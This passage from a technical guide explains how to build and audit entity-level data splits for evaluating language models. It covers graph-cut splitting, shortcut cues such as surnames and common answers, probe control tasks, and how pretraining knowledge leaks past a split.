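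When the largest component is too big, the first thing to check is whether bad links hold it together. One wrong match can join two large groups, and a placeholder value can join hundreds of records. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) linked customer-service conversations that shared a customer, order, phone number or email address. They left out generic example identities and values built into the simulator because these would have linked unrelated customers.

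Researchers can also ignore real entities that are very common, such as large countries. This often breaks up the block, but the split then no longer controls for those entities, so the write-up should list them.

Another option is to put the whole block into training. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* does something like this with a dataset that records which songs borrow from which. It puts 37 complex components into the training set, while 184 other components had to go into the test set for compatibility with older benchmarks. This approach still guarantees no overlap, but if the large block contains most of the well-known entities, the test set will contain few of them.

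### Cutting the graph

Babl and colleagues, who measured how much shared names inflate scores in name recognition, also proposed a way to divide a graph that is hard to split cleanly. It works as follows:

1. Make each record a node.
2. Connect records $i$ and $j$ with an edge whose weight is the number of entities they share, $A_{ij}=|E_i\cap E_j|$.
3. Fix the sizes of the training, validation and test sets.
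4. Use a graph-partitioning program (they used one called METIS) to find three parts of about those sizes such that the total weight of the edges between parts is as small as possible.
5. Count the entities that still cross between parts.

The sizes matter because the split that cuts the fewest edges often separates a single record from the rest. In the example with Turing and Einstein, no equal division removes the overlap completely. Separating A and B from C and D cuts one edge and leaves Princeton on both sides. Putting A with C instead cuts two edges and leaves both Turing and Einstein on both sides.

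Babl and colleagues tried the method on seven datasets. In the text, they report no remaining contamination on four of them, ACE05, ADE, GENIA and SciERC, but their chart also shows a fifth, CoNLL04, as clean. On CoNLL03 and NYT, the method only reduced the overlap. These results count only exact, case-sensitive matches as overlap. "U.S." and "United States" are treated as different entities, so some overlap probably remains even in the clean splits.

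If no entity crosses between parts, every component is intact, and assigning whole components would have worked as well. Minimum cut is therefore most useful when a large component has to be broken, which makes some overlap unavoidable. The researcher can then delete the records that still cross between parts.

Because the method minimises the number of links between the parts, it may choose a split that contaminates more test records than another split would. One test record that shares an entity with 1,000 training records adds 1,000 links, while ten test records that each share an entity with one training record add only ten. Common entities also make the graph very large, since an entity in 10,000 records creates nearly 50 million links. Babl and colleagues warn that large datasets need a lot of computing power.

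Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, treat the problem more generally. They look for the split with the lowest total similarity between items on different sides, subject to limits on the size of each part and the balance of classes within it. If similarity means the number of shared entities, this total is the same as in the minimum-cut method. They proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm quickly finds the best split in every case. Their program, DataSAIL, instead looks for a good split by grouping similar items into a fixed number of clusters and dividing the clusters between the parts. They designed it for molecules and proteins, but it accepts any data for which the user can supply a similarity measure.

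### Dropping records

A simpler approach is to choose the test records and then delete every training record that shares an entity with them. Gupta and colleagues did this for the *Instantiation* dataset, which contains 5,469 true pairs of an entity and a category, such as *Mumbai–city*, with 4,750 entities but only 577 categories. Splitting by whole components would have been of little use because every city connects to every other city through the word "city".

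With a single large test set, the deletions would have removed most of the dataset, so they divided the test data into 83 small folds and made a separate training set for each. They chose 83 so that the training sets kept 90% of their original size on average. Fewer folds would have removed more training data, and testing one pair at a time would have taken too much computation.

Training 83 small classifiers on fixed word vectors takes little compute, but fine-tuning a large language model 83 times is usually impractical. Someone working with a large model may have enough compute for only a few folds, and must then accept a smaller test set or a larger loss of training data.

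### Splits for pairs of entities

Many tasks are about pairs of entities, such as whether one company owns another or whether two drugs interact. Suppose the researcher holds out 20% of entities at random, and the two members of a pair fall on either side independently. Both are on the training side in $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ of pairs, and both are held out in $0.2\times0.2=4\%$. The remaining $2\times0.8\times0.2=32\%$ have one member on each side. These mixed pairs can't go into the training data, because they would expose the model to a held-out entity. They don't belong in a strict test either, because the model may have seen one of their members in training.

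| Entities held out | Pairs for training | Pairs for a strict test | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 20% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 30% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A strict test with 10% of all pairs would require holding out about 32% of entities, which leaves only 47% of pairs for training. With three entities per record and 20% of entities held out, the strict test contains only 0.8% of records. These figures hold only if all entities are equally common. Holding out an entity that appears in a tenth of all pairs would remove many more training pairs than the table shows. If the pairs fall into natural clusters, a split that follows the clusters will produce fewer mixed pairs. Joeres and colleagues look for such splits but still discard the mixed pairs that remain.

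Mixed pairs still make a good separate test of how a model handles a new entity paired with a familiar one. *Learning self-supervised molecular representations for drug–drug interaction prediction* recommends running this test alongside the strict one, because both use the same training data and the model doesn't need to be retrained.

The two tests can matter for different uses. *SPRINT*, a paper on predicting which proteins interact, describes an analysis by Park and Marcotte, who sorted the pairs in a large database of human proteins by how many of the two proteins had appeared in training. Both had appeared in 19.2% of pairs, only one in 49.2%, and neither in 31.6%. But in the usual test sets, both proteins had appeared in training in nearly all pairs, and methods score best on such pairs. Some benchmarks now let researchers vary the mix. *BEACON* (2026), a paper on matching product listings,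 uses one with test sets in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the entities are new.

Most pair tasks also need wrong pairs, such as a subsidiary matched with another company's parent. These are best made after the split, from entities on the same side, as Gupta did. Making them earlier would link unrelated families and could join them all into one component.

### Auditing the result

Checking for duplicate records can miss shared entities. In the scientist questions used by Tong and colleagues, no row appeared on both sides of the random split, but questions about the same person did. Splitting by task can also leave entities on both sides. Zhan and colleagues tested the memory of AI agents with 50 customer-service conversations, and found that a split by task would have left 71 retail and six airline identifiers of customers, orders and reservations on both sides. They instead assigned whole components,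 with 30 conversations for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing, and their audit then found no shared identifiers apart from the placeholders.

The audit should use some information that played no part in building the split. If "Turing" and "A. M. Turing" have different identifiers by mistake, comparing the identifiers will confirm that there is no overlap. A reasonable set of checks is:

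- Compare the lists of identifiers in the training, validation and test sets, and confirm that no two of them overlap.
- Compare the names too, after removing differences in case, punctuation and accents and adding known aliases.
- Search the full text of the training records for the names of held-out entities, including any background passages, since the step that extracted the names may have missed some.
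- Look for identical and nearly identical records on different sides.
- Check other things that could identify a record, such as customer numbers, speakers and source documents, and state which of them may recur.
- Read the most similar pairs of training and test records by hand.
- Check whether the input gives away the answer.
- Count the entities, records and labels in each part, and the records lost along the way.

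Gupta's code checks for shared families, companies, normalised names and duplicate pairs, and stops with an error if it finds any. This is safer than silently deleting the overlapping records, because an unexpected overlap usually means an earlier step went wrong.

*IRC-Bench* shows why it is worth checking whether the input gives away the answer. Its passages are supposed to describe an entity without naming it. A string search using Wikidata's aliases found the name in 25 of 25,161 passages (0.10%), which Aperstein and colleagues removed. They also gave a sample of 500 test passages to GPT-4o, which flagged 34 (6.8%) as possibly still containing the name or an obvious alias. GPT-4o can be wrong, but the string search was bound to miss some cases because Wikidata lists no alias for almost half of the entities. If the 6.8% rate holds for the whole test set, about 315 of its 4,633 passages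 give away the answer.

An entity-level split does not prevent the answer from leaking into the input. The training and test entities in *IRC-Bench* are completely separate, but a model could still score on the passages that contain the entity's name by copying it.

### What the split costs

The most obvious drawback of an entity-level split is that it leaves fewer records for training. A model trained on fewer records will usually do worse for that reason alone, so the drop in performance from the random split to the entity-level split doesn't measure memorisation alone. Cutting the random split's training set to the same size makes the comparison fairer.

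The balance of labels can also change, because whole groups of records move together. Babl and colleagues wanted at least 20 examples of each type of name in each part, and their first splits of ACE05 and GENIA fell short. Changing the ratio to 80/10/10 fixed this and kept contamination at zero. Because minimum cut doesn't use labels, Babl and colleagues advise users to count them afterwards and try several ratios. DataSAIL lets the user require that each class keep roughly its intended share in every part.

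The test set may also over-represent rare entities. Common entities have more links, so they tend to end up in the large component that goes to training, or in the records that the researcher drops. When each record has one entity, choosing entities at random avoids this bias, but a few very common ones can still end up in the same set by chance. To prevent this, the researcher can group entities by number of records and hold out the same share of each group. If a large component makes this impossible, the researcher can at least compare how common the entities are in the two sets.

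Scores on a new split of an old benchmark also can't be compared with published scores. Babl and colleagues accept this drawback for future datasets. For existing ones, they suggest keeping the original test set and also reporting clean F1, their estimate for new names. This requires no new split, but the original split determines how many new names the test set contains.

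## What a good score on new entities does not show

If a researcher has built the split correctly and the test entities did not appear in the base model's pretraining data, a fine-tuned model that answers most questions about them can't be reciting stored facts. It has learned something that carries over to new entities, but that may be much less than the researcher hoped. Splitting by entity leaves other regularities in the dataset that a model can use as shortcuts: the same answers are common in the training and test sets, the questions keep their wording, names contain clues, and the test entities belong to the same groups as the training entities.

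### Common answers

When a researcher randomly assigns entities to the training and test sets, each answer is about equally common in both. If 60% of the people in the training set are native speakers of French, about 60% of those in the test set are too. A model that always answers "French" then scores about 60%, regardless of the name in the question.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) showed in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* that training facts can give away some test answers even when the test uses separate facts about the same relations. They studied LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank facts such as "Dante was born in ___", with up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations. They ignored the names and always gave the most common training answer for the relation, which was right for 17.3% of the test facts on average. Other researchers had begun to train on such separate facts on the assumption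 that these couldn't give away the test answers, since knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't tell you where John Donne was born.

Trained systems do learn which answers are common. AutoPrompt searches for words to place around a name so that the language model BERT fills in a blank correctly. For the relation "position held", it chose words that led BERT to answer "bishop" for every test example. For the relation "continent", the answer is "Antarctica" in 72% of the examples, and both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, Zhong and colleagues' own method, led BERT to place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

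A baseline that gives the most common training answer to each type of question shows how well a model could score by guessing. Each type needs its own baseline score, because guessing works much better for some types than for others. In LAMA, the baseline was right 23.2% of the time for relations in which many entities share an answer, such as place of birth, but only 0.2% of the time for one-to-one relations such as capitals.

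### Fixed question wording

A model can also do well on new entities without understanding the questions. In the reading-comprehension experiment described earlier, Levy and colleagues trained one version of their model on real questions and another on arbitrary codes. The second version received something like "R17" and the name instead of "What did Steve Jobs do for a living?" It scored an F1 of 90.3 on new entities, slightly higher than the version trained on questions in several wordings, which scored 89.4. On relations absent from the training data, the version trained on codes scored 4.3 and the one trained on questions scored 39.6.

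If every question about doctorates has the same wording, the model only needs to learn to answer that string of words with the name of a university. A high score on new entities then does not show whether the model would understand the question if it were worded differently.

Levy and colleagues tested this by keeping one wording of each relation out of the training data. For example, "What is *x*'s job?" might appear only in the test, while the training data used "What does *x* do for a living?" F1 was 83.1 on the new wordings and 86.6 when familiar wordings replaced them. The loss was small, but the model had trained on many wordings per relation. A version trained on only one wording of each relation scored 75.8 on new entities, against 89.4 for the version trained on several. Levy and colleagues suspect that the single-wording version lacked useful paraphrases in its training data.

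### Cues inside the name

An entity-level split puts each person in either the training set or the test set, but the same surname can appear in both. If the training data includes forty people called Petrov, most of them born in Russia, the model can use the surname to predict the birthplace of a Petrov who appears only in the test set.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) built an artificial version of this situation in which they could set the strength of the cue. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determines an attribute. Otherwise, the attribute is drawn at random from all $K$ possible values.

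Take a model that has learned which value goes with each surname but knows nothing about the person in the question. Its best guess is the surname's value. This is right whenever the surname fixed the attribute, and also when the random draw happens to land on the same value, so its accuracy is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}.$$

With $\rho=0.9$ and $K=100$, that comes to 90.1%. Even with $\rho=0.5$, it is 50.5%. The check for common answers would not detect this if the surnames point to the 100 values about equally often, because always giving the same answer would then be right only about 1% of the time.

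A better check is to score the model only on test records in which the attribute differs from the surname's usual value. A model that relies wholly on surnames gets none of these right. But they make up only a share $(1-\rho)(1-1/K)$ of the test set, which is 9.9% in the example, or about 99 of 1,000 records.

Wang and colleagues tested whether such a cue makes false answers harder to detect. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on texts about 10,000 of the invented people, so the models couldn't have seen anyone else in pretraining. Then they asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from those texts, and of strangers they created by changing those people's middle names. Since the strangers don't exist, any birthplace a model gave for them counted as false.

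Wang and colleagues tried several ways of distinguishing the two groups of answers. Some measure how uncertain the model is about its own words. One uses attention, the mechanism by which the model weighs earlier words, and another trains a linear classifier on the model's internal activations. Some worked well when $\rho$ was zero, but they became much worse as it rose, and most failed at 0.9. The results were similar when the researchers gave the same material to SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model. As $\rho$ rose, the models also more often gave strangers the birthplace associated with their surname. A model with no information about a stranger would normally be uncertain, which is what the detectors rely on, and the surname seems to remove that uncertainty.

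Wang and colleagues trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people, but this didn't solve the problem. As $\rho$ rose, the models gave this answer less often for unfamiliar people, yet they also answered fewer questions correctly about the people whose facts they had been trained on, mostly because they refused questions they should have answered. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

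Wang and colleagues' analysis of kernel regression, a method that predicts a point's label from the labels of similar training points, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In their setting, labels follow a pattern 99% of the time in one region and are random, with even odds, elsewhere. They proved that, under certain conditions, a model that fits every training point and still predicts well becomes confident throughout the patterned region, including at points it has never seen. A confidence threshold therefore can't separate those unseen points from the training points. An extremely narrow kernel makes new points easy to recognise, but the model then acts as a lookup table and doesn't learn the pattern.

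The model's confidence about strangers is partly a side effect of generalising, which is what fine-tuning is supposed to achieve. If the strangers had been real people from the same population, a confident guess based on the surname would have been right 90% of the time, so it's hard to call that confidence misplaced. But it isn't evidence that the model has learned anything about the individual.

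Name cues are also strong in natural data. Zhong and colleagues trained a simple classifier, without a language model, that counts how often each word in a name appears with each answer. Averaged over all relations, it got 24.6% of LAMA facts right, compared with 17.3% for always guessing the most common answer. For "manufacturer", accuracy rose from 8.9% to 62.0%, because names like BMW M Coupe and Chevrolet Impala include the manufacturer. For "member of", it rose from 2.2% to 59.6%, apparently because anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. A person would use the same clues, and a model that ignored them would do worse. But a high score on "manufacturer" doesn't show that the model could identify the manufacturer of a car whose name doesn't include it.

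The wording of a question can have the same effect as a surname. Wang and colleagues also tied one attribute, such as profession, to one fixed phrasing during fine-tuning. A detector based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text, separated true from false answers almost perfectly without this link, but its performance fell sharply as the link grew stronger. In the training examples for refusal, they applied the link only to questions about unknown people, so the phrasing itself was a cue for "I don't know". Again the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Splitting the data by person would not have prevented this, because the same phrasing can appear in questions about different people.

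### Groups that span the split

If the training data contains other places in Kenya, the fact that a village is in Kenya is enough to place it roughly on a map. Gupta kept corporate families together in the benchmark on government suppliers to block this kind of inference. A study of geography shows how much such inference can matter.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether Llama-2 models contain a map of the world. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through the models, recorded the internal activations at the end of each name, and fitted a linear formula that predicts latitude and longitude from those activations. A formula or classifier fitted to activations in this way is called a probe. The test places were new only to the probe. Llama already knew of them from pretraining, and the study was about that knowledge.

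The probe was very accurate on held-out places, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 for the largest model (70 billion parameters), meaning that its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the probe might score well even if the model's activations recorded only which country a place is in. The probe could learn each country's coordinates from the training places and put every test place in the middle of its country. The coordinates would then come from the probe's training and not from the model.

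To test this, they removed whole countries from the probe's training data, one at a time. They did the same with US states and New York boroughs, and with periods of time in three datasets where the probe predicts a date. The error for each test item is the share of all items whose predictions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table gives the results for the largest model.

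| Dataset | Block removed | Error, block partly in training | Error, whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

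For places in the world, the error more than doubled when the probe's training data included no places from the same country, though it stayed well below the chance level. For New York, the error came close to the chance level. The error for dates barely rose, perhaps because the training data usually includes decades on both sides of a missing one, so the probe can interpolate.

The probe tended to put a held-out country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model encodes geography, while the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into degrees. They also acknowledged that the model might encode membership of regions that don't follow national borders, in which case holding out one country at a time would not remove the cue.

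Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, returned to the same data and asked how much the names alone give away. A name like "Iowa's Dallas County" includes the state. Garg trained simple predictors on the short letter sequences in each name, using the original division into training and test items and no language model. For places in the world, spelling alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.61. Garg treats this as a floor, $F$, and asks what share of the remaining variation the probe explains:

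$$\frac{R^2-F}{1-F}.$$

For Llama-2-70B and places in the world, this is about 0.77, so most of the original result holds. For New York, the floor was 0.33, while the largest model scored 0.36 and the smallest 0.22, so little evidence remains that the models represent the city's layout. The floor may be an underestimate, because a better predictor might get more out of the spelling.

Songs, films and books had the lowest floor, at 0.16, while the probe for the largest model reached 0.89. Gurnee and Tegmark had put all of a creator's works on the same side of the split. Garg suggests that this may be why spelling helped so little, since "Stephen King's" in a title doesn't help if no Stephen King title is in the training data. The New York split likewise kept buildings of the same complex together, but spelling remained useful there, probably because borough names and street numbers recur across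 complexes.

### Control tasks with random labels

Researchers who train probes have a well-known check on memorisation, and it is tempting to use it here too. It is the test with random parts of speech described earlier, which Hewitt and Liang call a control task. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is its selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

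For the ELMo vectors, selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the small neural network, although the two were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, still defines selectivity the same way, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses a control task for parts of speech in African languages.

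Selectivity is useful for designing a probe. Hewitt and Liang found that shrinking a neural network probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its accuracy on random labels from 92.8% to 80.6%, but its accuracy on real labels fell by only 0.1 points. Selectivity can also change a conclusion. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage may just mean that individual words are easier to identify from it.

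Low selectivity isn't always caused by the probe, though, because selectivity also depends on the model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially for all three probing methods when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a randomly initialised one. If memorising depended only on the probe, this change should have made no difference.

The bigger limitation is that the standard control task is of almost no use with an entity-level split. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* gives the accuracy of a probe that memorises perfectly. If a share $u$ of the test words are absent from the training data, and the most common label covers a share $m$ of them, the accuracy is

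$$1-u(1-m).$$

If 5% of test words are new ($u=0.05$) and the most common label covers 15% ($m=0.15$), a model that memorises the training labels and guesses the most common label for new words is about 96% accurate. When every test word or entity is new, $u=1$ and the accuracy is just $m$, the same as for a blind guess. No model can do better, however much it can memorise, because a new entity's random label is unrelated to the training data. The control task therefore measures a problem that the split has already removed, and a good result on it gives no information about common answers, wording, names or groups.

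The researcher can make the control task informative again by attaching the random labels to the suspected cue. For instance, the researcher can give each surname a random label and keep the same split of people. A model can then succeed on new people only by using their surnames. Wang and colleagues' setup with $\rho=1$ is in effect a control task of this kind. A high score would show that the model can learn the cue from the amount of data available, although it may not have relied on the cue in the real task.

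Zhong and colleagues used another method that suits an entity-level split better. They left the answers unchanged and randomised BERT itself, changing only its word vectors in one version and the whole network in another. They then trained each version on the usual facts. These models have no information about the world beyond their training data, so their correct answers about other facts must come from common answers, words in names and similar regularities.

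Together with the word-counting classifier, the scrambled models could predict 31% of the facts in LAMA. This changes how one reads the progress on the benchmark:

| Method | Facts that a control could predict | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt seemed to be better than hand-written prompts at retrieving facts stored in BERT. But its accuracy was 27 points higher than theirs on the facts that a control could predict, and only 2 points higher on the rest. OptiPrompt improved accuracy on both groups. The division is rough, because BERT may store some of the facts that the control predicted, and a better control might predict some of the others.

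### What else to hold out

The other way to deal with a shortcut is to hold it out of training, as researchers do with entities. What to hold out depends on the kind of generalisation the researcher wants to claim.

Holding out a relation tests whether the model can handle a new kind of question. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, each training set covered 84 relations and the test set covered 24 others. This was far harder than new entities or new wordings, but it still allowed shortcuts. In a small sample of 60 test questions with answers, the most useful clue was often the type of the answer. A question that starts with "when" needs a date, and if the sentence contains only one, the model can find the answer without understanding the relation. The model scored 73% with general clues like this, but only 18% when the type was peculiar to the relation, such as a singer's voice type.

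In a combination split, all the parts of a test question appear in training, but their combination is new. For example, the training data might contain Turing's profession and Einstein's doctorate, and the test might ask about Turing's doctorate. Because the test entities must appear in training, the same test records can't be used for an entity-level split.

*Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of novelty by sorting the test questions of existing datasets into categories. The researchers broke each question into its question word, verb, entities and remaining phrases, and human annotators checked the categories. The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers on Natural Questions.

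| System | Rewording of a training question | New combination of familiar parts | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 78.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| T5-11B | 81.5 | 17.5 | 12.6 |
| BART | 76.3 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

T5-11B and BART, which answer from memory, did worst on new entities. Fusion-in-Decoder, which can look things up, did worse on new combinations than on new entities, so testing it only on new entities would have overestimated how well it answers new questions in general.

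Liu and colleagues then took 100 questions with new entities and replaced those entities, in both the questions and the passages, with entities from the training data. Fusion-in-Decoder gave the same answer in 73% of cases, and some of the changes came from errors in the replacement. Three wrong answers became right. Unfamiliar names were evidently not the main reason for the system's errors, which makes sense because it can read about the entities in the passages.

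Combining familiar parts may not be what made the other questions hard. The top 20 passages contained the answer about equally often for both groups (74.7% and 75.4%), so retrieval doesn't explain the difference. But familiar entities are often large countries, and passages about these contain many plausible wrong answers. When asked how many farmers there are in the US, the system gave the number of farms (2.2 million) instead of the number of farmers (3.2 million). Questions about the US are also often ambiguous. On WebQuestions, a smaller dataset, two other retrieval systems scored about the same on new entities and new combinations. The comparison shows that the two tests measure different things, but not that one is always harder.

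Fusion-in-Decoder was also more accurate on questions whose pattern, such as "who plays [entity] in [entity]", was common in the training data. Liu and colleagues estimate that overall accuracy would rise by about 11% if the system answered all patterns equally well.

The held-out unit can also be an ordinary word. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* holds out verbs and covers eight English constructions. One is the resultative, as in "She hammered the metal flat", where the hammering makes the metal flat. The model classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A test verb may appear in training with a different construction, so part of what is new in the test may be the combination of verb and construction.

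The researchers fine-tuned two models with about 8 billion parameters each and tested them on two sets of handwritten examples. On the first set, accuracy rose from 57% to 66% for Llama and from 49% to 63% for Mistral, which suggests a grasp of the constructions that doesn't depend on particular verbs. The second set included sentences that have the same form as a resultative but a different meaning, such as "A famous emperor buried scholars alive", where the burying didn't make the scholars alive. On this set, accuracy rose from 33% to 39% for Llama and from 36% to 37% for Mistral, while random guessing gives 33%.

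Holding out verbs ruled out the possibility that the models had memorised verbs, but not that they relied on sentence form. The training data may have encouraged this reliance. In a sample of 100 examples that one of the researchers read, sentences that followed from the first were sometimes nearly copies of it, and contradictions often came from a single word with the opposite meaning. These patterns do not depend on the verb. The result reflects what this fine-tuning taught two small models and does not establish a limit on language models in general. GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning, scored 88% and 64% on the same two sets.

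Finally, a researcher can hold out a domain, meaning a whole kind or source of data, for example by testing a lie detector on a new kind of lie. Gurnee and Tegmark did something similar by removing whole types of entity, such as all books or all films, from the probe's training data. For the largest model, the error on historical figures didn't change, but the error on songs, films and books rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still put these works in roughly the right order in time, but its dates were off because it had learned from other types of entity, whose dates are distributed differently. As with the countries, the single score doesn't show that part of what the probe learned carried over.

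Holding out one of these units at a time is usually best. If a test changes the entities, wordings and domain together, nobody can tell which change caused a low score, though a high score would be impressive. The table lists the claim each unit supports and the shortcuts that may remain.

| Held out | Claim that a good score supports | What the model might still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | It can answer new questions about familiar entities | Stored facts about those entities |
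| Entities | What it learned is not tied to the entities in training | Common answers, fixed wording, cues in names, shared groups |
| Surnames or other parts of names | It does not need familiar names | Similar spellings, such as a common ending |
| Wordings | It understands familiar questions in new words | Stored facts, if the entities are familiar |
| Relations | It can answer new kinds of question | The type of answer that a question calls for |
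| Combinations | It can put familiar parts together in new ways | A common answer for one of the parts |
| Groups, such as families, regions or creators | It works beyond the groups in training | Larger groups that include the held-out ones |
| Verbs or other words | It can apply a pattern to new words | The form of the sentence |
| Domains | It works on another kind or source of data | Cues that both domains share |

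## How knowledge from pretraining passes through the split

Shortcuts can help a model even with entities that were in none of its training data. But most held-out entities are real people, places and companies, which usually appear in the pretraining data even though the split keeps them out of the fine-tuning data.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on questions about the doctorates of a few thousand scientists, holds out Alan Turing, and finds that the model answers "Princeton". The likely explanation has three steps:

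1. In pretraining, the model processed many texts about Turing and stored facts about him in such a way that his name can bring them up.
2. In fine-tuning, it practised on other scientists. It learned that this kind of question needs the name of a university, and how to get that name from what it has stored about a person.
3. In the test, Turing's name and the familiar question bring up the stored fact.

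The researcher could audit the split for a month and find no fault in it.

### How much a base model already knows

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) supports the first step for recent models. It estimates that models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have stored 95% to 98% of the facts it tests. They still fail to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answer directly, and 11% to 12% when they reason first. Training that only improves recall could therefore help these models use many facts they have already stored.

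Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented facts and found that they could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, even a model as small as seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But reaching that rate requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about one bit per parameter, and it fell much further when most of the training text was junk.

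A model is therefore less likely to have learned about obscure entities. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an older open model, rose from 25% on trivia questions with about ten relevant pretraining documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000. Questions with more relevant documents might simply be easier, so the researchers also retrained a model after deleting the relevant documents for some questions. Accuracy fell most on the questions that had originally had many such documents, which suggests that the documents themselves caused much of the difference.

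### The same split with different pretraining

When a model is pretrained on web text, it is hard to separate what it learned about an entity in pretraining from what it learned in fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating the pretraining data themselves. They invented 100,000 people and, for each, independently drew a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. The employer determined the person's place of work. A computer then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

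They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies of all 100,000 people. Then they fine-tuned each model on six questions about each person in one half of the group, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half, counting only exact answers as correct.

This design mostly prevents the shortcuts that usually still work under an entity-level split. The names are random, so a model can't infer a birthplace from a surname. There are 200 possible birth cities and 300 universities, so a model that always gave a common answer would rarely be right. (Place of work is an exception, because 13.7% of the employers are based in New York.) A model that answers most questions about the held-out people correctly must therefore be using their biographies.

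Accuracy on the held-out people was 9.7% when each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, and 96.6% when each had five biographies with different wording and sentence order. The table also shows the intermediate versions.

| Pretraining text about each person | Accuracy on held-out people (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography, usual order | 9.7 |
| One biography, sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
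| The same six sentences in five shuffled orders | 70 |
| Five differently worded biographies, usual order | 41 |
| Five differently worded biographies, shuffled | 96.6 |

The split, questions and facts stayed the same, but the score rose from about 10% to 97% because the pretraining text presented the facts differently. The score therefore mostly measured how pretraining had stored the facts.

The models scored low even though they had memorised the biographies. After pretraining on single biographies, they could predict the first word or word piece of each fact in the text with over 99% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, they could also answer nearly all the questions about the training half, but they couldn't answer the same questions about anyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li tried larger models (up to 682 million parameters) with up to 1,350 passes through the biographies and many fine-tuning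 settings, but none of this solved the problem.

To find out why, they ran biographies through the pretrained models and used probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, to predict each fact from the activations at several points in the text. When the model had been pretrained on one biography per person, a probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. When it had been pretrained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, probes predicted all six facts almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

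The single-biography model had apparently learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton who studied communications at MIT works for Meta". That is enough to continue the biography, but a question about Anya Forger's employer contains only her name. The model trained on varied biographies had linked the employer directly to the name. The single-biography model's results on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, fit this explanation well. It answered 33% of those questions correctly, far more than for most other facts.

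Another set of probes received only a person's full name. Across versions of the pretraining text, their accuracy closely tracked the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the questions. So one could have predicted the held-out score fairly well from the probes before any fine-tuning on questions.

Whether a model can answer questions about a person also depends on pretraining text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the pretraining data, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had a single biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, or from 10.0% to 76.3% with more realistic biographies written by a language model. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect. Having seen many facts about celebrities in varied forms, the model also stored facts about everyone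 else under their names. So it is risky to assume that a model can't answer questions about a person just because the pretraining data mentions them only once or always in the same words.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the pretraining data, along with everyone's biographies. Accuracy on questions about the other half was 86.6%, even with one biography per person. The model first learned the answers for the people in the questions, then connected those answers with their biographies, and only later began to answer questions about the other half. Web text contains many questions and answers, so a real base model has probably had some of this training before fine-tuning.

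These were small models trained on an artificial dataset hundreds of times over, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a commercial model. But well-known people resemble the five-biography case, since websites describe their lives in many different wordings and orders. If two models are fine-tuned on identical data and learn the same thing from it, their held-out scores could still differ widely if only one of them already had well-organised knowledge of the test entities.

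### How little fine-tuning it takes

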